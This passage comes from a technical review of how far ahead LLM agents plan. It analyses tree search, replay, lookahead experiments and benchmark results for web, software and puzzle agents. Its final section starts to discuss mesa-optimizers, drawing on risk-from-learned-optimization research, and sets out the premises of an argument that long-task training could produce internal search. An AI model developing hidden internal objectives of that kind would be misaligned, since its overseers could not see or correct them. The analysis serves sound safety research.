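Chen and colleagues tried choosing training steps by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the expert's words were to the weaker model. Training on the 30% of steps with the highest perplexity gave an average score of 53.2 on familiar types of task, below the 59.9 for randomly chosen steps and the 65.9 for steps picked by GPT-4o. They explain that perplexity also reflects the expert's style, so an unusual phrase can make an unimportant step look surprising. On unfamiliar types of task, training on GPT-4o's picks gave 38.4, barely above the 38.0 for random steps.

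Using a language model to choose steps did not help in a small test by Ding and Zhang, who restarted software agents from selected steps on 50 issues. The agents solved 27 issues when a language model chose the steps, 28 when the steps were chosen at random, and 30 when a simple rule favoured rarely explored files and steps with many paragraphs of reasoning. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but the language model's judging cost $1.87 per issue, more than the $1.44 for the agent's own work.

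All these signs indicate where a model is uncertain or where a choice looks important, but none measures how far ahead the agent would have to look. They also help least when a model is confidently wrong, which may be typical when a bad design looks attractive at first.

### Biases in replayed runs

Restoring a state exactly is harder than restoring its files. Ding and Zhang save the changes to a program's files at each step and reapply them later. If the agent has changed anything else, such as by installing a package, their system repeats the earlier actions instead. It detects such changes by pattern matching, so it could miss an unusual one. Branches would then start from a slightly different state than the original run.

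Li and colleagues took more precautions. They froze all package versions, replayed recorded responses from websites, and ran each task three times to check that the results were consistent, which removed 6.8% of the candidate tasks from one of their two sources. Some variation remained, for example in the order in which the system lists files. More rollouts average out random variation of this kind, but not an error that affects every branch in the same way. Replaying the original action from the restored state helps with such an error, because the original action's rollouts then contain it too, as the alternatives' rollouts do.

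Excluding tasks that can't be replayed reliably introduces its own bias. Tasks with changing websites, limited resources or permanent effects are the hardest to replay, and trial and error is also least reliable on them. A study limited to resettable tasks could therefore find little depth because it had removed the tasks most likely to require it. Chen and colleagues likewise had to leave out games that set a new random goal on every restart.

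The choice of candidate actions matters just as much. *SE-Agent* (2025) reports that repeated attempts by software agents tend to follow similar paths, with mostly superficial differences. If all five candidates are versions of the same repair, their success rates will be close, and the step will appear unimportant even if a different design would have worked much better. Li and colleagues also skip steps at which the model is nearly certain, which excludes confident mistakes. In 12% of their 20,000 logged branches, the sampled alternative was immediately invalid. Candidates from other models or from people would make the comparison fairer, though they still might not include the best action.

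A weak base policy can reverse the ranking of two good candidates. Suppose an agent can either patch a badly structured module or redesign it. A weak model passes 40% of the time after the patch and 20% after starting the redesign, because it seldom finishes the redesign. A stronger model passes 45% of the time after the patch and 80% after starting the redesign. The weak model's rollouts correctly show that it should choose the patch, but not that the patch is better in general. If the weak model almost never succeeds, finding any difference also takes many rollouts. Telling a 1% success rate from 2% takes about 2,300 per action.

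When a strong base policy repairs a mistake, the pass rate may not show it. If an agent passes 95% of the time with either of two data formats, the choice between them will not appear pivotal, even if one format forces the agent to rewrite half the program. Researchers should therefore record how many actions each rollout takes as well as whether it passes.

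## What tree search adds to web, software and research agents

A tree search compares possible actions while the agent is still working and uses the comparison to choose the next one, whereas replaying a finished run shows only afterwards which actions would have worked better. Tree search is a form of external search because a program outside the model keeps track of the alternatives. If long tasks require deep lookahead, tree search should improve agents' performance a lot. It often improves performance somewhat, but it also gives agents more attempts, more checks of their work and a chance to undo mistakes, each of which can raise success rates without any lookahead.

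### How a tree search runs

The tree starts from the agent's current state and branches wherever the program tries more than one action. Suppose an agent has to find a cheap red car on a website for classified adverts. The search repeats five steps:

1. Propose: the language model suggests several actions, such as opening the "cars" category or typing "red car" into the search box.
2. Execute or simulate: the program carries out an action and records the page that appears. If trying the action is too risky, a model can predict the page instead.
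3. Score: a model estimates the chance of success from the new page.
4. Back up: the program passes this score to the earlier actions that led to the page, for example by giving each action the average or the highest score found after it.
5. Choose: the program continues from the most promising state. When it reaches its limit, the agent takes the action with the best score.

Suppose the category page scores 0.4 and the search results score 0.6. With one step of lookahead, the agent types "red car". A second step might find a page scoring 0.9 reachable from the category page, and nothing above 0.5 reachable from the search results. The agent would then open the category page instead, and the second step helps here only because the first scores were wrong.

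### Early gains on websites and code repositories

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, tested a search of this kind on WebArena, which has 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a forum and other sites, and VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks that also require understanding images. At each state, GPT-4o suggested an action 20 times, and the program kept the five most common actions. GPT-4o also scored each page 20 times as a success (1), on the way to one (0.5) or a failure (0), and the program averaged the scores. The search looked at most five actions ahead and examined at most 20 states before the agent moved. The agent then went to the highest-scoring state, so the search had no separate backing-up step.

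Tree search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. The agent was limited to five actions both with and without search. This limit does not explain the gain, since GPT-4o without search scored only 19.8% on VisualWebArena when allowed 30 actions.

For software, Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, used Monte Carlo tree search, which favours actions that have scored well so far but also tries some that it has rarely visited. Their program stored versions of the code in a tree so that the agent could return to any of them. It allowed up to three branches from each state and 100 rounds of search per issue. On the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set from the same source as SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o solved 31.0% with search and 25.7% without, a difference of 16 issues. The average gain over five models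 was about five percentage points, or 30% of the score without search. (The published average of 23% divides each gain by the score with search.)

Antoniades and colleagues give an example of such a gain. An agent edited a mathematics library, ran some tests, saw them pass and finished. The scoring model detected that the tests had missed some cases and gave the solution a low score, with a written explanation. The agent went back, wrote new tests, watched them fail and then repaired the code. The paper reports that the issues solved only with search often involved this kind of feedback. The feedback was on existing work, so the agent did not have to foresee anything.

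### When the environment cannot be saved

To compare two actions by executing them, the program has to undo the first before trying the second. Koh and colleagues reset the whole website and repeated the actions that led to the chosen page, because a browser's back button can lose typed text. This becomes slow in long runs, since trying one alternative at every step of a 100-step run would mean repeating 4,950 earlier actions.

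Software agents usually work in containers, which are isolated environments. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, argue that programs cannot reliably save and restore a running container. Existing tools may lose memory that several processes share, and rerunning the same commands can give a different result because the time or the order of background processes has changed. SWE-Search saves only the files, which leaves out these parts of the state.

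Zainullina and colleagues therefore tested two methods that never return to an earlier state. In one-step lookahead, the agent proposes four actions, a separate model called a critic scores them, and the agent executes only the best. In trajectory selection, the agent attempts the task several times from the beginning and the critic picks one of the finished attempts. They trained the critic on 80,000 runs, each labelled with whether it had solved its issue. The success rates on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified were:

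| Method | Qwen-72B, trained on software tasks | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| One-step lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of five attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Lookahead and best of five | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Best of ten attempts | 37.6% | not tested |
| Lookahead and best of ten | 44.1% | not tested |

Every attempt in the table could restart up to ten times if the agent ended without submitting a solution, for example because it ran out of context. Without these restarts, a single attempt by Qwen succeeded 16.2% of the time, 6.6 percentage points less than with them. On all 500 issues, Qwen reached 40.8% with eight proposals per step and 15 attempts.

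For Qwen, one-step lookahead did as well as choosing among five complete attempts, and probably used much less compute, because most of the compute in a long run goes to reading its history and writing a few more proposals adds little. This is good evidence that agents can improve by choosing single actions more carefully. It also fits the theory that one step is enough when the value estimates are good. The critic learned from final results, so its score for an action could reflect consequences many steps later, even though the search stopped at that action. Critics that gave more weight to distant results did better, partly because the agent became less likely to skip reproducing the bug or testing the repair. The experiments did not include lookahead of two or more steps, so we can't tell whether it would have helped further.

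Web agents also take some actions that have permanent effects, such as placing an order. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a search that postpones such actions. It treats most button clicks as risky. After a risky click, it checks whether the browser sent the kind of request that changes data on the server. If so, it discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page. To return to an earlier page, it repeats the necessary actions in a second browser tab and gives up if the result differs from its saved copy. Only about 37% of the actions it flagged as risky changed data.

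With GPT-4o on WebArena, WebOperator's success rate rose with the number of steps it could take:

| Total steps allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24.4% |
| 10 | 42.7% |
| 15 | 48.4% |
| 20 | 54.6% |

An agent without search would also do better with more steps, since it can't finish a ten-action task in five. The table therefore shows how much WebOperator gains from a larger budget, but measuring the gain from search would require testing an agent without search on the same budgets. Dihan and colleagues also list ScribeAgent, which does not use tree search, at 53.0%.

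A more informative experiment added the parts of WebOperator one at a time on 155 tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 74 |
| Removing unavailable and invalid actions | 83 |
| Proposing several varied actions and merging duplicates | 85 |
| Adding a basic tree search | 80 |
| Full system | 93 |

More than half of the total gain of 19 tasks came before the researchers added any tree search. Adding basic search then lowered the score by five tasks. That drop could be due to chance, but the basic search clearly did not help much by itself. Most of the later improvement came from new rules for choosing among the proposed actions, such as leaving risky ones until later. In about 40% of the full system's successes on WebArena, the agent returned to an earlier state at least once, though it might have completed some of those tasks without backtracking.

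The need to save states also limits what we can learn about depth from these experiments. As with replay, the hardest cases to include are commitments that are difficult to reverse, because the program can't try both options and go back. It has to predict the consequences, so any gain depends on how good the predictions are.

### Backtracking without simulating the future

An agent can also use a tree to organise work it has already done. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent save its progress at intermediate points, each with a short summary. The model then reads all the summaries, picks a point to resume and writes an instruction for the next piece of work. The program restores the files from that point and shows the model the history that led there, without the abandoned attempts. The system does not simulate future actions or score the saved points.

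On SWE-bench Verified, Li and colleagues compared TreeFlex with FoldAgent, a system that handles subtasks in temporary branches and keeps only a report of each. They also wrote a version of FoldAgent with instructions to divide a repair into many small subtasks. All three systems used the same model with nine billion parameters and could keep about 32,000 tokens in view:

| System | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
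|---|---|---|
| FoldAgent | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| FoldAgent with small subtasks | 49.5% | 45.2% |
| TreeFlex | 51.1% | 54.9% |

The differences after training probably overstate the value of the tree. FoldAgent with small subtasks was almost level with TreeFlex before training, but got worse with training. Training rewarded it for a repair only if it formally finished the task, while the final test also accepted correct code from unfinished runs. TreeFlex trained on 250 tasks and the original FoldAgent on 217. After training, TreeFlex also took 113 turns and 29 minutes per attempt, compared with FoldAgent's 49 turns and six minutes.

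After training, TreeFlex rarely needed to backtrack on these software tasks. The share of runs that returned to an earlier point fell from 43.0% before training to 12.2%, while the success rate rose. At least three quarters of the successful runs after training therefore never went back. A shorter, cleaner context may have helped more than backtracking, but the researchers did not run a plain single-path agent on the software tasks, so we can't measure how much the context helped.

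On BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers difficult questions by searching a fixed set of documents, TreeFlex was compared with a single-path agent. With a trained four-billion-parameter model, TreeFlex answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and the single-path agent answered 41.5%. Giving the single-path agent room for 254,000 tokens raised its score only to 42.7%. More space for its history did not make up the difference, though TreeFlex also looked up far more documents.

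### Search over complete solutions

In research work, a search often compares complete solutions instead of individual commands. An agent writes a program, measures how well it works, revises it and measures again. Each node in the tree is a complete program, and the search algorithm selects which one the agent revises next. The simplest alternative is best-of-n sampling, in which the agent makes n separate attempts and keeps the one that scores best. Agents got their best results on RE-Bench with this method.

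Fang and Wang (2026), in *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, compared ways of choosing the next candidate when every method had the same number of tests. They found that ordinary Monte Carlo tree search spread a small budget over too many branches. Their own method, ExTS, spends more of it on improving candidates that already score well:

| Task | Alternative | Alternative's score | ExTS |
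|---|---|---|---|
| Improving prompts for HotpotQA questions | GEPA, an existing search | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| Improving prompts for checking claims | GEPA | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Hard programming problems | Ordinary tree search | 18.1% | 19.1% |
| Identifying molecules from measurements | K-MSE, an existing search | 89.8% | 91.0% |
| Designing a question-answering workflow | Always revising the latest version | 89.3 | 91.0 |

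The workflow task is the most relevant to whether branching helps, because it compared ExTS with a single line of revisions. ExTS scored 1.7 points higher, but the single line's results varied by about that much across three repetitions. The clearer benefit was a drop in cost from $36.70 to $15.26. The single line had to carry a growing history of revisions, while ExTS usually built on a candidate with a shorter history.

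These searches can test a candidate's current quality, but they can only estimate how much it will improve. A mediocre design may have more potential than a polished one. ExTS estimates this potential from the results of earlier revisions in the same branch, so it has little information about a design whose benefits appear only after several poor versions. The tasks are also much quicker to test than most machine-learning research, where a single training run can take hours. A search there would make far fewer attempts in the same time.

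### What a gain measures

Since a tree search changes so many things at once, separating their effects takes different comparisons:

| Possible reason for a gain | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Best-of-n sampling with the same total computing |
| Better checking of results | The same attempts with a different scorer |
| Ability to undo mistakes | The same agent with and without access to earlier states |
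| Cleaner context | The same path with and without the abandoned attempts in view |
| Lookahead | Different depths with the same proposals, scorer and number of scored states |

Extra attempts alone can greatly raise the chance of success. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that tree search commonly brings gains of 10 to 40% in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the finished answer. These gains are relative to greedy decoding, in which a model always takes its most probable next token and produces one answer, so they include the benefit of extra attempts. The survey calls for a standard way of reporting how much computing each method uses.

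When compute is roughly equal, the advantage of search is smaller but does not always disappear. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, Koh and colleagues ran their agent several times and picked the best run with the same scoring model as the search. Success levelled off at about 30% after seven runs. A small tree search, using about as much compute as five runs, reached 32.0%, a difference of about four tasks. A search four times as large reached 37.0%. More runs probably would not have matched that, since their success had already levelled off.

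Li and colleagues made a similar comparison on BrowseComp-Plus. One TreeFlex run used about 30 retrieval calls, each a search or the opening of a document. Five runs of the single-path agent used 27 and, by majority vote, answered 44.0% of questions correctly. TreeFlex led a single run of that agent by 7.3 points and the five-run vote by 4.8, so extra attempts explain perhaps a third of the original difference. TreeFlex does not look ahead, so the rest must have other causes, such as reusing partial progress or keeping failed attempts out of the model's context.

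Koh and colleagues also varied how far their search could look, which is the closest any of these agent studies comes to measuring lookahead:

| Actions ahead | Success on 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 (no search) | 24.5% |
| 1 | 32.0% |
| 2 | 35.0% |
| 3 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 37.0% |

Searching one step ahead accounts for 7.5 of the 12.5 points gained. With five proposals per state, a one-step search examines at most six states, counting the current one. A two-step search could reach 31, so at two or more steps the limit of 20 states applies and the amount of searching is similar. Going from two steps to five added two points, or four tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from looking one or two steps ahead. However, the agent had to stop after five actions, so the experiment could not have detected a benefit from looking dozens of steps ahead. Search also helped least on tasks that take a person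 ten or more actions, where success rose by 4.7 points, compared with 9.5 on those that take four to nine.

Better checking had a larger effect than extra depth. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's scores with the benchmark's true result, success rose from 37.0% to 43.5%. The true result is zero for every unfinished task, however close the agent is to completing it, so it cannot help the search choose between two unfinished pages. It only identifies a success once the search has found one. It still produced the best score of all, so trying more states and stopping when one succeeds can account for a large gain.

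Knowledge of a website can also replace tree search. In *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a GPT-4o agent a memory that it filled as it worked through the tasks. After each task, a model wrote notes on what different pages were for, where to find them and how to carry out common jobs. The agent then received up to five notes of each kind for its next task. It solved 31.9% of VisualWebArena tasks, compared with 26.4% for the tree search of Koh and colleagues. The paper gives two estimates of the reduction in tokens relative to tree search, "at least 3 times" and "dozens of times".

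An agent that remembers where a link leads doesn't have to open it to find out, much as an experienced engineer can choose between two data formats without trying both. The comparison between the memory agent and the search agent is uneven because only the memory agent could learn from earlier tasks on the same sites. The two agents also used different software to read and operate web pages. With the memory agent's newer software, GPT-4o solved 26.2% of tasks without search or memory. Memory therefore added 5.7 points, and the rest of the apparent gain over the original 18.9% came from the software and the higher limit on actions. Together, those two changes added about as much as tree search did.

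### Why a small gain does not prove a task is shallow

A search can fail to help because there is nothing to find or because its scores are poor. Suppose an agent faces two options and would otherwise choose between them at random. If the options differ in their chance of success by D, and the search picks the better one with probability r, the gain from search is

$$\text{gain} = \left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) D$$

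Two very different tasks can then give the same result:

| | Success after better option | Success after worse option | Search picks the better option | Success without search | Success with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice matters little, good scores | 64% | 56% | 100% of the time | 60% | 64% |
| Choice matters greatly, poor scores | 80% | 40% | 60% of the time | 60% | 64% |

These tasks look alike in the last two columns, but in the second task, a perfect scorer would have raised success by 20 points instead of four.

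The same thing happened on VisualWebArena. When the search used a single GPT-4o judgement of each page instead of the average of 20, success fell from 37.0% to 28.5%. The gain over no search shrank from 12.5 points to four, although the tasks, agent and search depth were the same. Someone who had run only the single-judgement version might have concluded that planning helps little on web tasks.

Looking further ahead can make poor scores more harmful. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and the error grows with the number of scores. If every state is equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of five scores is about 0.12 too high on average, and the highest of 25 is about 0.20 too high. Zainullina and colleagues saw a related effect in their software agents, whose failed runs received higher scores when one-step lookahead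 had selected the actions. Adding proposals also stopped helping at eight per step, which they attribute to the critic's limits.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) attributes the failure of tree search in its experiments to unreliable early scores. On 23 sets of mathematics problems, the highest-scored of eight complete solutions was right 72.7% of the time. The most accurate tree search reached 71.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the tree searches produced considerably more text. At least one of the eight solutions was correct in 79.8% of cases, so in about 7% of cases the model found a correct answer that the scorer failed to choose. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search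 depends on the early scores, while best-of-n can use the more reliable final ones. The paper tested one small model on mathematics, so the numbers may not apply to agents, but an early design choice in a long software project would presumably be even harder to score.

The proposals can also be too similar, as in replayed runs. Antoniades and colleagues found that, without written feedback, their agent often repeated nearly the same action when it returned to an earlier state, so its tree could have many branches but only one distinct plan.

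A fairer test would use choices that replay has shown to matter and score the options with many rollouts instead of a single model's rating. If extra depth still made no difference, that would be evidence that the choices were shallow for that agent.

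## Experiments that change how far ahead an agent plans

Some researchers have varied planning depth directly, in small environments where they can work out which early choices are bad. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* reports one such experiment with questions about a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things linked by the relations between them. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, an agent takes one step along the "director" link from the film to a person, and a second step along the "place of birth" link to a city.

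Questions in one of the three test sets, WebQSP, mostly take one or two steps, and those in another, CWQ, typically take two to four. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not cause a failure. They compared four ways of choosing the next link:

- Single step: score each available link by how promising it looks now, and follow the best one.
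- Beam search: keep the eight partial paths with the highest total scores, and extend all of them.
- Lookahead: add each link's score to that of the best-looking link after it, and follow the link with the highest total.
- FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), the paper's own method: simulate 16 paths of up to three steps, let a language model compare whole paths, credit the results to the first links, take one step and start again.

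The accuracy figures are averages over four models and two agent frameworks:

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Trap chosen at first step | Correct answer after a first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

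### Myopic traps

The traps in the table are "myopic traps", first steps that rank among the best by immediate score but make the answer unreachable, or much further away than another first step would. The researchers found the traps by inspecting the graph, and required every test case to include a safe alternative. A method that follows the highest immediate score will often choose a trap, so the 55.6% does not measure how common traps are in ordinary questions.

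The researchers also chose the first step for the agent. All the methods performed equally well when that step was correct, and all of them failed when it was a trap. The researchers give no success rates for this test, but it suggests that nearly all the benefit of lookahead came from the first decision. After a correct first step, choosing one link at a time was good enough. However, the paths were only a few steps long, so the agent had few chances to make a later mistake.

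FLARE beat single-step choice by 11 to 12 points on all three sets. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model with FLARE also beat GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of six comparisons. But FLARE helped almost as much on WebQSP (11.7 points) as on CWQ (12.0), even though WebQSP questions need fewer steps. If depth were the main reason for the gain, we would expect a larger difference between the two sets. FLARE also uses more compute, and its scorer compares whole paths instead of adding up scores for single links. The extra compute is an unlikely explanation, because FLARE stayed ahead in the paper's tests when every method had the same token budget. The better scorer could still account for much of the gain.

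### What the worst-case proof shows

The paper also proves that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Its Proposition 3.1 starts with any scoring rule û that ranks action a above action b in some state s. The proof then builds an environment in which neither action earns anything immediately and only one further action is available after each. That further action earns nothing after a and a reward of M after b:

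$$\hat u(s,a) > \hat u(s,b), \qquad R(a)=0, \qquad R(b)=M$$

The greedy agent takes a and earns nothing, while the best policy earns M, which can be as large as we like. For example, a programmer might choose library a because it has better documentation, then discover that only library b can read the customer's files. Widening the search doesn't solve the problem if it still ranks actions by the same scores. A beam search that keeps eight actions drops the good one if nine bad ones score higher.

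The proof constructs an environment for each scoring rule, so it shows that every such rule fails in some environment. Even an engineer with thirty years' experience must have preferences that are wrong in some conceivable project. The proof does not show how often a capable model's preferences are wrong in ordinary projects. The paper's bound for agents that look k steps ahead has the same limitation, because its proof puts each reward just beyond the k steps the agent can see.

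The score û also need not be a Q-value. The Q-value of b is M, so an agent that acted greedily on accurate Q-values would choose b immediately. The decision depth in this example is therefore one. The agent fails because it values its options badly, which either lookahead or better values could fix.

### Whether written reasoning is greedy

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* treats step-by-step reasoning by language models as a form of greedy choice. This fits the single-step method in the graph experiment, which takes whichever link has the highest immediate score, but it is much less convincing as a description of written reasoning in general. Before acting, a model can write out what would probably happen after action a and after action b, find a problem and revise its choice. This is external search in text, even if the model does it badly. The graph experiment used Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o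 mini, none of which had learned to reason at length before answering.

The paper's own results on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, also count against the equation. A plain step-by-step agent completed 61.3% of tasks, and 77.8% with FLARE. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% without a separate search program. The paper credits this agent with partial lookahead.

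*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) gives the greedy view some support. The researchers used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict its final answer at different points in its written reasoning. On three tasks with several dependent steps, the probes were correct about half the time early in the reasoning, no better than chance, and 94 to 99% of the time near the end. The models therefore seem to work out such answers as they write. They could still be planning ahead, though, just as a person who analyses a chess position on paper may compare several lines before choosing a move, without knowing the best one at the start.

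### One step at a time or the whole task at once

Many agents choose one tool call, read the result and then choose the next. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared this with writing a complete plan at the start and revising it only when a call fails. Both kinds of agent had the same tools, examples and nearly identical instructions. They answered about 3,000 questions from databases and Wikipedia, including some from GrailQA and WebQSP. Averaged over four models, the results were:

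| Questions | Whole plan | One step at a time | Input tokens for one step at a time, relative to whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 86.2% | 85.9% | 2.7 to 4.7 times |
| GrailQA | 77.4% | 73.5% | 1.6 to 3.6 times |
| WebQSP | 77.9% | 76.8% | 3.1 to 3.7 times |
| GraphQ | 65.2% | 60.3% | 1.3 to 3.5 times |
| Combined HotpotQA questions | 56.0% | 58.3% | 1.4 to 1.9 times |

Planning one step at a time and planning the whole task scored within four points of each other in 17 of the 20 pairings of a model with a set of questions. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for nearly all of the gap on GrailQA and GraphQ, where it scored 15 and 17 points lower when planning one step at a time. When it planned this way, it repeated a call that had just failed on 29% of GrailQA questions, compared with 2% when it planned the whole task. The largest difference in the other direction was for Qwen3-235B, which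 scored ten points higher one step at a time on the combined HotpotQA questions.

Otani and colleagues also made the tools less forgiving, for example by returning only the top search result. In most settings, performance fell by similar amounts with both methods, even though checking after every step should be most useful when tools are unreliable. Success also fell as the longest chain of dependent calls grew, and the step-by-step agents usually handled long chains no better. *The Horizon Gap* takes these findings as evidence that constant monitoring is unnecessary on well-defined tasks of this kind. Otani and colleagues also limit their conclusion to such tasks and say planning one step at a time may still be better for exploratory work.

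Success with a plan written in advance doesn't mean that the model searched deeply to find it. One of the example questions asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The plan follows from the wording: look up Google, look up Instagram, find its parent company and compare the two numbers. The longest chain has three calls, but there is no early choice whose consequences the agent must trace through later ones. Writing this plan is more like recalling a recipe than choosing a chess move. The opposite also happens, when a task is impossible to plan in advance although each step is easy:

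| Task | Complete plan possible at the start? | Long sequences to compare? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question from a familiar database | Yes | No |
| Fixing 20 test failures that appear one at a time | No | No |
| Finding a forced checkmate in five moves | Yes | Yes |
| Running a company in a changing market | No | Probably |

Two other studies varied the length of plans without measuring depth in this sense. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) asked models to predict the next one to three actions, and every model became less accurate as the number of actions rose. Accumulating errors alone could cause this, as they can in a long task made of shallow steps.

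*Efficient Agents* (OPPO, 2025) tested a GPT-4.1 agent that rewrote its plan after every one, two or four steps while answering general research questions. It got 53.3%, 57.6% and 53.3% right, respectively, and 30.8% of the hardest questions right at every setting. Replanning every two steps gave only seven more correct answers than the other settings, which could be chance. Raising the limit on steps from four to eight improved accuracy more, by 11 points, but raising it to 12 added less than one point.

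### A simulated company over 500 days and 50 days

Question answering rarely involves delayed consequences. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a harder test, in which agents run a simulated software company for 500 days. An agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. Costs are often immediate, while the effects on revenue and reputation may take weeks. The agent never sees how satisfied customers are and has to infer it from cancellations, support records and social media posts.

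Of 16 models, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million in their best run out of three. Claude Fable 5 did best, with $12.6 million. A simple set of rules that used no language model made $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. The rules involved no planning ahead during a run, but the researchers had chosen their settings by trying many combinations. Experience from earlier runs, which the models lacked, therefore took the place of planning ahead.

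Chen and colleagues then cut the period to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that time. No model they tested finished above its starting cash, so the full simulation's length alone cannot explain the failures. Removing the simulated competitor but keeping the length at 500 days made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Cutting the period to 50 days also changed the problem. A company with no customers has to spend money before it earns any, and the researchers note that large investments pay back much later, so a good strategy could still be behind on day 50. To tell bad decisions from a lack of time, we would need to compare the agents' results with the best result possible in 50 days.

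### Acting on predicted observations

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can never pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, a model that proposes a move, generates a picture of the board after it and uses this picture to choose the next move. The researchers trained it on puzzles with two boxes and tested it on puzzles with four. They varied how many moves it made before seeing the real board again, and compared it with a version that had learned only to propose moves:

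| Moves between views of the real board | With predicted pictures | Moves only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | not tested |
| 3 | 53% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 2% |
| 10 | 15% | 0% |
| No further views | 19% | 0% |

The difference at five moves is large, but this version of Agima follows a single line of play and never compares alternatives. The pictures help it keep track of the board. Replacing them with blank images cut success at five moves from 40% to 1%. Perfectly accurate pictures raised success only from 40% to 43%, so the remaining failures came mostly from choosing poor moves. In a Pac-Man game, accurate pictures raised success from 37% to 81%, which suggests that prediction errors were the larger problem there.

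The researchers also trained a version on the same puzzles to compare two complete plans before acting. They tested it on positions in which a mistake has delayed consequences, without showing it the real board again. It solved 60% of those with two boxes, compared with 22% for the single-line version. With three boxes, the rates were 48% and 39%, but with four boxes the comparison no longer helped (24% and 27%). Comparing plans also helped on Pac-Man levels with myopic traps, where going to the nearest food first looks safe but lets a ghost cut off the rest. On one such set of levels, success rose from 22% to 54%, although comparing plans also required generating more pictures.

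Further training that rewarded only solved puzzles made the model more selective about when it compared plans. Before this training, in only 32% of the cases where the model considered a second plan had it predicted that the first would fail. Afterwards, it had predicted failure in all of them. Another version, which tested alternatives at single moves, increasingly did so where a wrong move could make the puzzle unsolvable. Rewards for success can therefore teach a model when to look ahead, at least in a small world with frequent traps. The model made these comparisons in text and pictures it generated, so they are external search, not evidence of search within its activations.

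### How software work compares

These environments differ from multi-hour software tasks in ways that affect how much lookahead is worth:

| Setting | Feedback | Undo | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph questions | Immediate scores that can mislead | Agents seldom recover from errors | Selected by the researchers |
| Database and document questions | A failed call is visible at once | Looking something up changes nothing | Probably few |
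| Simulated company | Noisy and often weeks late | Spent money is gone | Delayed loss of customers |
| Sokoban | Withheld for several moves | Impossible for a box in a corner | Frequent |
| Typical benchmark software task | Errors and tests within minutes | Usually easy for files | Few by design |

The value of looking ahead depends on how long a mistake takes to undo. In the graph experiment, lookahead reduced the share of traps chosen by 32 percentage points. The same reduction would save a programmer an average of almost an hour per trap encountered if each mistake took three hours to fix, but only about a minute and a half if the programmer could fix it by restoring old files in five minutes.

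Nobody appears to have counted the traps in multi-hour software tasks. Researchers could estimate the number by replaying runs and counting a step as a trap whenever the agent's top-ranked option leads to success much less often than another option.

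## What shallow tasks imply for internal search

If deep choices are rare in multi-hour software tasks, training on such tasks may do little to produce networks that search internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how training could produce such a network. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the trained network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek "mesa", meaning "below".

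The definition concerns how a system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do this. Similarly, a coding agent might finish a day's work without comparing any alternatives internally. Lookahead alone doesn't meet the definition either, because a network can work out the consequences of one line of play without comparing it with others.

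### The argument and its premises

The argument that training on long tasks favours mesa-optimizers has five premises:

1. Developers train a model on tasks that take skilled people many hours.
2. These tasks require lookahead, so an agent does well only if it compares the consequences of different sequences of actions.
3. Learned habits and value estimates cannot replace this comparison.
4. The comparison takes place in the network's activations, not in written reasoning or a surrounding program.
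5. Gradient descent can find a network that makes the comparison.

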